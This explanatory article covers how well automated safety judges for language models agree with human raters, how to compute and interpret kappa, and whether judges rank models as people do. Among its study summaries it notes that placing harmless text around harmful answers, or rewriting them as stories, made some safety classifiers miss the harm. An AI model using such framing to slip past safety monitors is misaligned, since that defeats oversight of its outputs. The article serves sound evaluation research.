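Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that developers define exactly what they are measuring and check that the quantities they compare would support the intended claim. Developers should also check that complying with each prompt would really be harmful. They should report the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method, and correct the scores statistically if the error rates differ significantly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that developers who allow repeated attempts should fix the number of attempts before the test and report both the single-attempt and the cumulative rates.

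Most of this requires more care than money, but measuring each model's error rates is expensive. In the earlier example, a 1.8-point difference in FPR was enough to hide a true gap of two points. If both FPRs are about 2%, people would have to label about 1,500 harmless answers from each model to measure the difference to within one point either way. Without a judge, about 1,900 human-graded answers per model would usually be enough to detect the gap between 6% and 4%. Checking the judge well enough to trust it on a gap this small therefore takes most of the human labeling needed to replace it.

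The cost would be easier to justify if a developer could reuse the judge's error rates in later tests. But the rates may change when the prompts change, as they seem to have done in the MLCommons benchmark, or when a new model refuses in a new way.

The TPR is harder still to measure because measuring it requires harmful answers. If 4% of a model's answers are harmful, people have to read about 2,500 answers to find 100 harmful ones. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that examples of rare violations are costly to collect, and say that a good labelled set needs answers from several models.

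Even 600 expert-labelled answers can be too few to measure a judge's error rates precisely for each model. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), five experts from the research organisation FAR.AI labelled 600 answers from four models, and reviewers then relabelled the 84 on which the judge and the experts disagreed. The final labels included no harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the judge's TPR could not be calculated for either model. The 95% interval for its FPR was 0% to 3.7% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.8% to 11.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge's FPR could therefore differ between these two models by more than enough to reverse a two-point gap.

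This uncertainty hardly affects the leaderboard's main result, because the models were so far apart. In the expert-guided tests, Timm and colleagues found 385 attacks that worked on Grok 4.5 for most requests in at least one area of risk, and none that worked this broadly on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A developer who measures a wide gap can use the formula to work out how large the judge's errors would have to be to produce it. Suppose two models score 20% and 5%, and the judge catches the same share of harmful answers from each. If the models were really equally harmful, the judge's FPR would have to differ between them by at least 15 points. About a hundred labelled harmless answers from each model would usually be enough to rule that out.

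## How well do safety judges match people, and people one another?

Published checks usually find that safety judges agree with people's labels on 80% to 95% of answers. A much larger audit of answers to jailbreak attempts found judges barely better than chance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the answers were very different. People also disagree with one another about harm, in some areas so much that no judge could match them all.

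### What developers find when they check a judge

Developers typically check a judge by having people label a few hundred answers and counting how often the judge gave the same label. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked a panel of five language models this way for *Omni-SafetyBench*, a benchmark for models that accept sound, images and text together. Three annotators labelled 500 answers, and their majority verdict matched the panel's majority 92.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82.

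Those figures are averages over three questions: whether the model understood the request, whether it refused, and whether its answer was harmful. On harm alone, which is what a safety score counts, agreement was 89.6% and kappa 0.78. Pan and colleagues attribute 61.5% of the disagreements to borderline severity, 25.6% to cultural context, and only 12.8% to plain errors by the judges. But this sorting is itself a judgement made after the fact. The number of disagreements is also uncertain, because they describe 39 about harm, while 89.6% agreement on 500 answers implies 52.

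Other recent checks found similar results. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants that see the world from the user's viewpoint, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of three annotators about whether an answer was unsafe for 93.8% of 225 answers. Agreement on the other questions ranged from 80.0% to 96.4%. The researchers chose the judge's threshold for one of those questions using the same 225 answers, which probably inflates that result a little.

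*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared a Claude judge with one human annotator on 185 answers and found a kappa of 0.86 overall, 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 for text that mixes the two. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge matched six annotators on 86.7% of their labels. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two judges and three people scored 80 samples on 20 safety principles, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. Those 1,600 scores come from only 80 samples, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,600 independent checks would be.

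Agreement was lower in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), where one person sorted 105 answers by the kind of behaviour they showed and the automated labels matched theirs on 68.6%. Some of the mismatch came from answers that mixed several kinds of behaviour.

### What kappa adds

Like accuracy, raw agreement can mislead when harm is rare. Two judges that each flagged 2% of answers at random would agree on 96% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

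kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Zhou and colleagues provide a good case. They had a second judge, GPT-4o, regrade 250 answers. One judge marked 21 as unsafe and the other marked 19, and the two agreed on 95.2%. Those numbers imply the following split:

| | Other judge: unsafe | Other judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| One judge: unsafe | 14 | 7 |
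| One judge: safe | 5 | 224 |

If both judges had placed their flags at random, they would have agreed on 85.3% of the answers (0.6% unsafe and 84.6% safe). Kappa is therefore (0.952 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. Most of the 95% agreement came from answers that neither judge flagged. Of the 26 answers that at least one judge flagged, they agreed on 14.

Ranking checks by kappa can give a very different order from ranking them by raw agreement. The table includes a mental health test from *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), which simulated counselling conversations and asked two experts whether the counsellor's replies were harmful. The figures for chance agreement follow from the published agreement and kappa.

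| Comparison | Same label | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges, Zhou and colleagues | 95.2% | 85% | 0.67 |
| Judges and people on harm, Pan and colleagues | 89.6% | 53% | 0.78 |
| Judge and first expert, Lee and colleagues | 86.8% | 80% | 0.33 |
| Judge and annotators, *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 54% | 0.71 |
| Labels and one rater, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* | 68.6% | 28% | 0.56 |

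The lowest kappa comes from a check in which the judge and the expert agreed on 86.8% of conversations. Lee and colleagues describe the judge's alignment with their experts as strong, but their figures imply that the first expert called 82 of the 91 conversations harmful, and that the judge agreed on 75 of those and on only four of the nine the expert called harmless. A program that called every conversation harmful would have matched this expert 90% of the time, more often than the judge did.

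Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common harm is in the labelled sample. Pan and colleagues' results imply that about 43% of their 500 answers were harmful, and that the panel caught about 89% of those and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. If the panel made errors at the same rates on a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time, raw agreement would stay at about 90%, but kappa would fall from 0.78 to 0.43.

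The panel would probably do better than that on a safer model's many plain refusals, but a kappa from a sample with many harmful answers doesn't apply to a model that rarely gives them. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included extra unsafe answers in their human check, so its kappa of 0.86 is not comparable with the 0.67 between their two judges.

### Near chance on answers that had fooled another judge

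The evidence least favourable to automated judges comes from Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open models using five methods, from asking directly to Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, graded every answer. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as harmful.

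Human labellers found harm in only 1,437 of these answers, or 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages, printing 78% beside the harmful answers.) They defined harm broadly, judging whether the model was willing to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The labels seem fairly reliable, since the researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

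Schwinn and colleagues also built a balanced set of 2,746 answers, half of them labeled harmful by people, and ran four other judges on it. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Changing the score threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. When JailJudge scored Llama's answers, for example, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

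This does not mean judges are near chance on ordinary output, because the labelled set contains few of the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set as harmful. The set also leaves out any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The study therefore measures how well judges recognise false alarms in hard cases, and can't show their overall accuracy or how much harm they miss. Schwinn and colleagues chose this design because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget.

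An invented example shows how one judge can do well in a developer's check and fail in an audit of this kind. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers:

| Kind of answer | Number | Marked as harmful by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless, but resembles harmful help | 500 | 450 |
| Plain refusal | 9,000 | 0 |

On all 10,000 answers, the judge is right 95% of the time and its kappa is 0.62. If people label only the 1,000 answers in the first two groups, the same judge is right 50% of the time and its kappa is 0.

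The hard cases affect a safety score out of proportion to their number. Half of this judge's flags are false, so the model with a true harm rate of 5% would score 9%. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues found that the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate by the judge's count but the lowest once they corrected for false alarms, which had built up over its thousands of tries.

Asking several judges does not solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges almost all agreed with one another but not with the human labels, and when three were wrong about an answer, the fourth usually was too. Average accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges graded most accurately. But they chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new answers might be lower. A test limited to those requests would also leave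 out the harms that are hardest to judge.

### Apologies and stories

Judges also react to wording that has nothing to do with harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 language models that compared two answers and chose the safer one or declared a tie. One test paired an answer with a copy that was identical except for an apology added at the start, so the right verdict was always a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo, the most affected judge, the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won exceeded the share it lost by up to 98 percentage points.

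The apology's effect was much smaller when the two answers differed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of answers from two models and added the apology to everything one model had written. This moved that model's win rate by at most 15 points, and by no more than about two points for two of the 11 judges. The order of the two answers mattered more, with shifts of up to about 30 points. Longer wording made little difference, and invented citations tended to make an answer look less safe. At least one judge, Command R, marked apologetic answers down. A jury of three models with partly opposite biases was more robust than most single judges but was still affected by apologies and order.

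The 11 judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But the experiment shows that ordinary validation can miss this kind of error. If most safe answers in a labelled sample contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree well with people on that sample. It would agree with them far less often on answers from a model that apologises and complies anyway, or from one that refuses without apologising.

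Style alone can have a similar effect on judges that grade one answer at a time. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. They collected new human labels for the rewritten versions, and these matched the originals on at least 99% of answers. Some judges, however, missed far more harm when the answer read like a story:

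| Judge | Harm missed, original | Harm missed, story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

Each of the 50 harmful answers accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes could be chance, though the rise for the HarmBench classifier is 12 answers. Deliberate tricks caused more errors. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, missed all 50 harmful ones.

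People gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels, so human indecision can't explain these results. A model that tends to answer in stories would therefore get a safer score from the HarmBench classifier than one that gives the same help in a list.

### Some kinds of harm are harder to judge

Agreement also varies by subject. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparison of paired answers, the judges agreed with the human verdict on 62% to 71% of all pairs. On child sexual abuse material, the best judge reached 78%, well short of the 97% agreement between two human specialists. No judge reached 60% on self-harm, but the self-harm figures come from only 108 pairs and could be off by about nine points either way.

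Part of that gap may come from the instructions. The researchers told the judges to declare a tie when two answers were equally safe, but encouraged the annotators to choose the better-written one. A judge that followed its instructions would therefore have disagreed with people on some of these pairs.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges with one another on two groups of answers. The first group responded to requests about violence and other overt harm, most of which the model refused. The second made automated decisions about people or gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters.

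On the English answers about violence, pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.60. On the advice, they gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. Most judges called almost all the advice safe, so they often agreed, but this doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the study can't show which judge was right. The judges disagree partly about policy, which a more capable judge would not settle.

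Specialised classifiers also differ by subject. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before they answer, compared three classifiers and found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks and financial crime, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. A developer that changed the mix of subjects in its test could therefore widen or narrow the gap between two models without changing either model.

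Two automated judges can give nearly unrelated verdicts on mental health conversations. Lee and colleagues regraded their counselling conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model from a different company. It gave the same verdict as GPT-4o-mini on 41% to 62% of the counsellor's replies, depending on which model played the counsellor.

### How much raters disagree

Experts do not always agree about mental health either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated the same 360 answers on eight factors, using a shared rubric and instructions. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors. Researchers often treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, where a safety score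 matters most.

Yet *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that clinicians can agree well on the same subject, with a reliability of about 0.77 among themselves. The GPT-4o judge reached 0.81 against their consensus, and adding it as another rater barely changed the group's reliability, which was 0.76.

The difference probably comes mostly from what the raters had to decide. The clinicians in the suicide study rated specific conduct, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to a human, and chose from defined categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The psychiatrists gave five-point ratings, and each applied their own coherent clinical philosophy. *PsychoSafe* (2026) found a similar contrast when the same two annotators answered different questions. Their kappa was 0.85 on whether an answer refused and 0.89 on whether it referred the user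 elsewhere, but only 0.20 on whether it had a sound psychological basis and 0.29 on whether it was relevant.

Precise criteria can help even raters without clinical expertise judge consistently. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for judging answers to users who show signs of psychosis. Non-specialist raters who used them reached substantial agreement, and a single language model matched their consensus slightly better than a jury of models did. Such criteria help partly by settling in advance what experts might dispute. High agreement therefore shows that raters applied the rules in the same way, but another group of clinicians might have written different rules.

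### The highest agreement a judge could reach

Disagreement among raters limits how often any judge can agree with them. Suppose a share q of raters would call a particular answer harmful. Two raters picked at random agree on it with probability q² + (1 − q)². A judge does best by always siding with the majority, which gives it a probability of q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, of agreeing with a random rater.

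If raters are unanimous on 80 of 100 answers and split 70 to 30 on each of the other 20, two random raters agree on 91.6% of the answers on average. The best possible judge, which always gives the majority's answer, agrees with a random rater on 94%. Li and colleagues found that a judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. A judge can do this without understanding harm better than people do, as long as it sides with the majority more often than a single rater does.

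If two random raters agree on a share a of answers on average, the ceiling for agreement with a single rater lies in this range:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ ½ × (1 + √(2a − 1))

The ceiling on how often a judge can match a single rater is lowest when raters are unanimous on some answers and evenly split on the rest, and highest when every answer is equally contentious. The annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed with one another on 88.9% of labels, so the ceiling was between 88.9% and 94.1%, and the judge's 86.7% was already close to it. The two parents who graded answers for CAREBench agreed on 78%, so no judge could be expected to match a single parent on more than about 87%. These limits are rough because they assume that raters come from the same pool and because the samples are small. With 90 comparisons, the 88.9% could be off by six or seven points in either direction.

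Developers can raise the highest agreement a judge can reach by combining several raters' labels into one verdict. On an answer that splits raters 70 to 30, one rater gives the more common label 70% of the time, a majority of three gives it 78% of the time, and a majority of nine gives it 90% of the time. In the example above, the best judge's agreement with the human reference would rise from 94% with one rater to 96% with three and 98% with nine. Results from judges validated against a majority of three are therefore not directly comparable with results from judges validated against one person, because the majority gives judges an advantage.

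### Noise and division

Raters can split 70–30 on whether an answer is harmful for two reasons. Each rater may be unsure and call the same answer harmful seven times out of ten, or 70% of raters may always call it harmful while the other 30% never do. The two cases look the same when each rater gives only one label, but adding raters helps only in the first.

A larger panel helps when raters are unsure, because their errors cancel out and the majority reflects the way most of them lean. If the raters instead belong to two groups with firm and opposite views, adding more of them only gives a more precise estimate of each group's size. A judge could then match the majority on every answer and still contradict the smaller group on every answer the two groups dispute.

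In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the disagreement among three psychiatrists looks more systematic than random. Their ratings differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that neither averaging the ratings nor adding more raters would resolve this. Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, but their ratings do show that experts who share training and a rubric can still apply different standards.

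Finding such divisions in the general public takes many ratings of the same text. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes one of the largest collections, with more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024). The researchers recorded each rater's location and gender for 990 of the conversations, and race or ethnicity, gender and age for the other 350. They found systematic differences between groups of raters, and expect that finer groupings would reveal more. An average over all raters would hide those differences, and a panel of three could not represent all the groups.

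A division of this kind can change which model people call safer. Suppose models A and B each give 500 answers. Everyone agrees that 10 of A's answers and 20 of B's are harmful. A also gives 20 frank answers about using illegal drugs more safely, which one group of raters considers harmful and the other considers responsible:

| | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who object to the drug answers | 6% | 4% | B |
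| Raters who accept them | 2% | 4% | A |

If 70% of a large panel objects to the drug answers, the majority labels put A's rate of unsafe answers at 6%, and B is rated safer. If only 30% objects, A's rate is 2%, and A is rated safer. Adding raters in the same proportions makes either result more certain but doesn't reduce the disagreement between groups. Reporting each group's verdict separately would show that disagreement, but it requires enough raters from every group, and the DICES paper leaves open how many are enough.

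## Can a judge that errs on single answers still rank models as people would?

A judge that errs on single answers can still rank models as people would if its mistakes don't favour any particular model. Even a judge that is wrong about four answers in ten will then rank models correctly, given enough answers, because the mistakes average out. In recent tests on chat models, some judges came close to having no such bias, while others made mistakes that consistently favoured some models over others. People in those tests judged which answer they liked better, not which was safer.

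This works for side-by-side choices much as it does for rates of harm. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on a share w of prompts. The judge picks the same winner as people on a share a of prompts, whichever model people preferred. Then

judge's win rate for A = ½ + (2a − 1) × (w − ½)

If people prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts and the judge agrees with them 60% of the time, the judge gives A a win rate of 52%. The judge still ranks A first, but A's lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to two, so distinguishing that lead from chance takes about 25 times as many prompts.

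Now suppose the judge matches people's preferences on 50% of the prompts where they prefer A, but on 75% of those where they prefer B. It still matches them on 60% of all prompts, but A's win rate falls to 40%, so the judge ranks B higher.

### Rankings of 63 chat models

The best evidence that a judge that errs on single answers can still rank models as people would comes from *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), which tested 48 judges. Forty were language models prompted in different ways, and eight were reward models, which developers train to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Each judge graded 63 chat models' answers to 500 prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on public votes.

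The best judge put about 92% of model pairs in the same order as the voters did (a Kendall's tau of 0.83). Some small reward models did about as well as much larger language models. *Judging the Judges* (2025) also found that small judges, and even a simple word-matching metric, could give a reasonable signal for ranking models.

How well a judge graded single answers did not reliably predict how well it ranked models. Some judges that did better on RewardBench, a test of choosing between two answers, produced worse rankings. The wording of the task mattered nearly as much as the language model used as the judge. Asking the judge to rate each answer generally worked better than asking it to compare each answer with a fixed one from an older GPT-4 model.

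Some judges exaggerated the differences between models. When people preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues suggest that disagreement among voters pulls human win rates towards 50%, and that judges may also rely on cues that identify answers from strong models. A wide gap in a judge's scores can therefore correspond to a much narrower gap in human votes. The exaggeration did not seem to harm the rankings, since judges that exaggerated more tended to rank models better (r = 0.55).

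Errors distorted the rankings more when they favored or penalized particular models. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated a version of GPT-4, giving it a median rank of 38th when people had placed it 27th. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings (r = −0.56).

The study's results are hard to apply to closely matched models for two reasons. The 63 models varied widely in quality, so many pairs were easy to order. The judges also graded answers to different prompts from those used for the human votes, although the two sets were designed to be similar.

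### Five judges on the same answers as the voters

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) avoided the second problem by giving judges the same answers that voters had seen. It used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering nine models in 33 pairs. Each comparison consisted of a user's request, answers from two unnamed models and the user's vote for one of them. Five judges from three companies graded each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order. If reversing the order changed a judge's verdict, the comparison counted as a tie.

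The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the main results. They expected judges to agree poorly with single votes but rank the models well, with a median tau above 0.8. The observed median was 0.67. The last two columns of the table cover the 23 pairs on which people had a statistically significant preference.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Matches the vote when it picks a winner | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs with a significant winner | Winner the same as people's |
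|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | about 69% | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | about 70% | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | about 64% | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | about 63% | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | about 54% | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

The third column, estimated from each judge's kappa and its share of ties, shows that the kappas are not as bad as they look, though their median is only 0.22. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges and found a similar difference on one common set of chat questions, where kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

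The results for Haiku and Flash-Lite support the hopeful argument. When they picked a winner, they contradicted about three votes in ten, but they ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of models as people did. They also needed fewer judgments than people. With 25 verdicts per pair, each reliably reproduced the human choice on 22 of the 23 pairs, while people needed at least 50 votes on eight of those pairs. A judge that applies a consistent standard can be less noisy than a series of different voters.

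GPT-6 Luna did not meet this condition. If its mistakes had been random, its win rates would have been so close to 50% that only one or two of the 23 pairs would have been significant. Instead, it found a significant winner in 14 pairs and was wrong about half of those. Han and Kim caution that tau over nine models is too coarse to separate random mistakes from systematic ones, but Luna's scores by company show a clear pattern. On a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, it rated Anthropic's models, which voters had ranked in the bottom three places, 0.245 higher than voters did.

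Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so the result may reflect that setting rather than the model. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna still failed to settle on the human choice for 16 of the 23 pairs, and Opus failed on eight.

The two larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they did not test this. If so, a judge could rank models differently from people and still be right about which answers were better, but it would not suit a developer who wants to know what people would choose.

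### What a second judge's agreement is worth

A developer without human labels might repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge ranks about 80% of model pairs correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If their mistakes are identical, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, the same as one judge alone.

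Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, one from each company. On average, 80% of the single judges' significant verdicts matched the human choice, compared with 90% of the verdicts that two judges shared. This looks like a solid gain, but it came entirely from removing Luna's mistakes:

| Source of the verdict | Right | Pairs with a verdict, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 of 23 | 23 |
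| Luna alone | 7 of 14 | 14 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 23 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 8 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite got the same pair wrong, so combining them changed nothing. Adding Haiku to Luna removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a verdict. A developer who sees two judges agree on one pair can't tell which case applies. Frequent disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one judge is unreliable, though not which one. A majority vote among all five judges was right on 20 of the 21 pairs it decided, but its overall ranking was less accurate than Haiku's or Flash-Lite's.

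Unanimity among a larger group of model judges can be weak evidence of what people prefer, too. Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, had twelve models judge 1,460 recent comparisons. Han and Kim report that when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

The judges may have been right in some of the other 39.4% of cases, because each comparison had only one user's vote, and that user may have preferred an answer that most people would reject. The same doubt applies to Han and Kim's own count. On comparisons where all three cheaper judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. But across the 23 model pairs, where many votes are averaged, the three shared only one wrong conclusion. Much of the apparent shared error on single answers was therefore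 probably noise from voters. The 60.6% is a better guide to how unpredictable a single user is than to how often twelve judges would pick the wrong model.

Judges can also share a mistake about a whole model. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' ranking of six systems with the systems' scores on ScholarQA-CS2, an automated test of long, referenced answers to scientific questions. Elicit came fifth with the experts and second by the score. It accounted for three of the four pairs that the final rankings put in opposite orders. Leaving it out raised tau from 0.40 to 0.70.

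When Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with language models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the judges' overall scores correlated strongly with one another (0.73 to 0.92), but their agreement with the experts' ranking hardly improved (tau of 0.40 to 0.53). All the judges used the same scoring rules, so any error in those rules would partly carry over to each judge. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, changing the judge often changed the order of the models. The judges' rankings also matched human panels' rankings poorly (Spearman correlation usually 0.35 or less).

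### Judges that favour related models

A judge may favour answers from the model it is built on, or from other models by the same company. Arena reports that language models chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers. In Han and Kim's data, the preference varied a good deal between judges. The table shows how far each judge overrated its own company's models relative to voters, minus its average overrating of other companies' models, in points on a 100-point scale.

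| Judge | Extra credit for its own company's models |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −4, no clear difference |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14 |

These preferences were large enough to move models in the rankings. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both placed it fourth. The most damaging preference was Luna's for another company's models, so avoiding judges from the same company as the models being compared would not have been enough.

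Flash-Lite favoured its own company's models more than any other judge did, yet it produced one of the two best rankings. Voters had put Google's two models first and fourth, so favouring Google exaggerated the order people had already chosen. Haiku also exaggerated that order, rating Google's and OpenAI's models higher than voters did and Anthropic's lower. Both judges may have been more decisive than voters, like some of those that Gera and colleagues tested. But if they favour Google's models regardless of quality, they could do much worse on a set of models in which people prefer Anthropic's. Data on nine models from one period can't show which explanation is right.

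Other research gives reasons to doubt that judges generally favour themselves. Gera and colleagues found some cases of self-preference, but no consistent effect across different ways of prompting a judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier experiments often confused self-preference with other causes, and that correcting one flaw in the design of those experiments could reduce the measurement error by 89.6%. A developer should therefore measure self-preference with its own judge and models instead of assuming a standard correction.

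A judge's preference for one company's models should matter most when a developer compares its own model with a competitor's. If the developer compares two versions of the same model, the judge would give both roughly the same advantage, and most of it would cancel out in the gap between their scores.

### How close the models are

Agreement with people also depends on how close the models are, as it did for translation and summarization metrics. Hwang and colleagues measured this by recalculating agreement for subsets of their six systems, which they chose using the experts' final ranking.

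| Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Score agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two very different systems | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three very different systems | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six systems | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The three best systems | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| The two best systems | 55.3% | 43.4% |

The 43.4% and 44.6% figures may be no worse than guessing, because experts could declare ties and a tie counted as a match only with another tie. Each pair of systems averaged only about 40 comparisons, so the percentages for two systems are rough, but a difference of 40 points is too large to be due to chance.

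Experts' agreement with one another also fell when the two systems were close, but by only 18 points. Human indecision therefore probably explains part, but not all, of the score's decline. Hwang and colleagues grouped systems by human ranking, as Gao and colleagues did, so these figures don't apply to a particular score gap.

When two models are far apart, judges can also do well by favouring the stronger one. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined mathematics problems where one of two answers was correct. Judges' accuracy in picking the correct answer correlated closely with the gap in the two models' overall performance (r² above 0.78). The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly and so sway judges even when their answers are wrong. If so, a safety judge might rate a capable model that writes well as safer than it is.

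Training a judge on human votes may help with strong, closely matched models. Arena says that its reward model, trained on millions of votes, predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading language models. It also found that language models had trouble choosing when neither answer was clearly better. But Arena is describing its own product, and the gain is in predicting single votes, which doesn't show how much better the reward model would be at ranking closely matched models.

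### Preference is not harm

None of these studies asked people which model was safer. Han and Kim's judges picked the response that "better serves the user's request", and the Arena voters picked the answer they preferred. If a user asks for help with a weapon, the answer that serves the request better may be the more harmful one. A judge that ranks models exactly as Arena voters do could therefore rank them badly on safety.

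Some judges may also refuse to grade harmful material. Opus refused 76 of Han and Kim's 10,000 grading requests and Sonnet refused 39, too few to affect the results much. Refusals would probably be more common in a safety test, and concentrated on the worst answers. Leaving those answers out would remove some of the best evidence that one model is more harmful than another.

The Llama experiment by Wan and colleagues compared judges' scores for whole models with human harm labels, but it covered only two models, whose human scores were nearly equal. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, compared ratings from its alignment leaderboard's judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with those of 50 participants on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.84. It also found that judges favored related models by only 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and decided not to correct for this.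 These results are encouraging, but a high correlation on single answers does not establish that people would rank the models in the same order.

Human checks of a safety benchmark can also test its scenarios rather than its judge. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), people confirmed that the benchmark's 904 scenarios were realistic, which supports the choice of prompts rather than the grades.

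A judge's mistakes may also cancel out less in harm scores than in general preference scores. Harmful answers are rare, so a judge that mistakes one model's typical refusal for a harmful answer can add enough false alarms to hide a small gap between models.

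## How could an agreement table for a safety score be built?

A literature search in December 2026 found no published agreement table for a safety score. Such a table would group pairs of models by the gap in their safety scores and show how often people agreed with the score about which model was safer. The procedure from translation research would mostly work for safety scores, but it needs people to judge many more models than safety studies usually compare.

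### The closest published results

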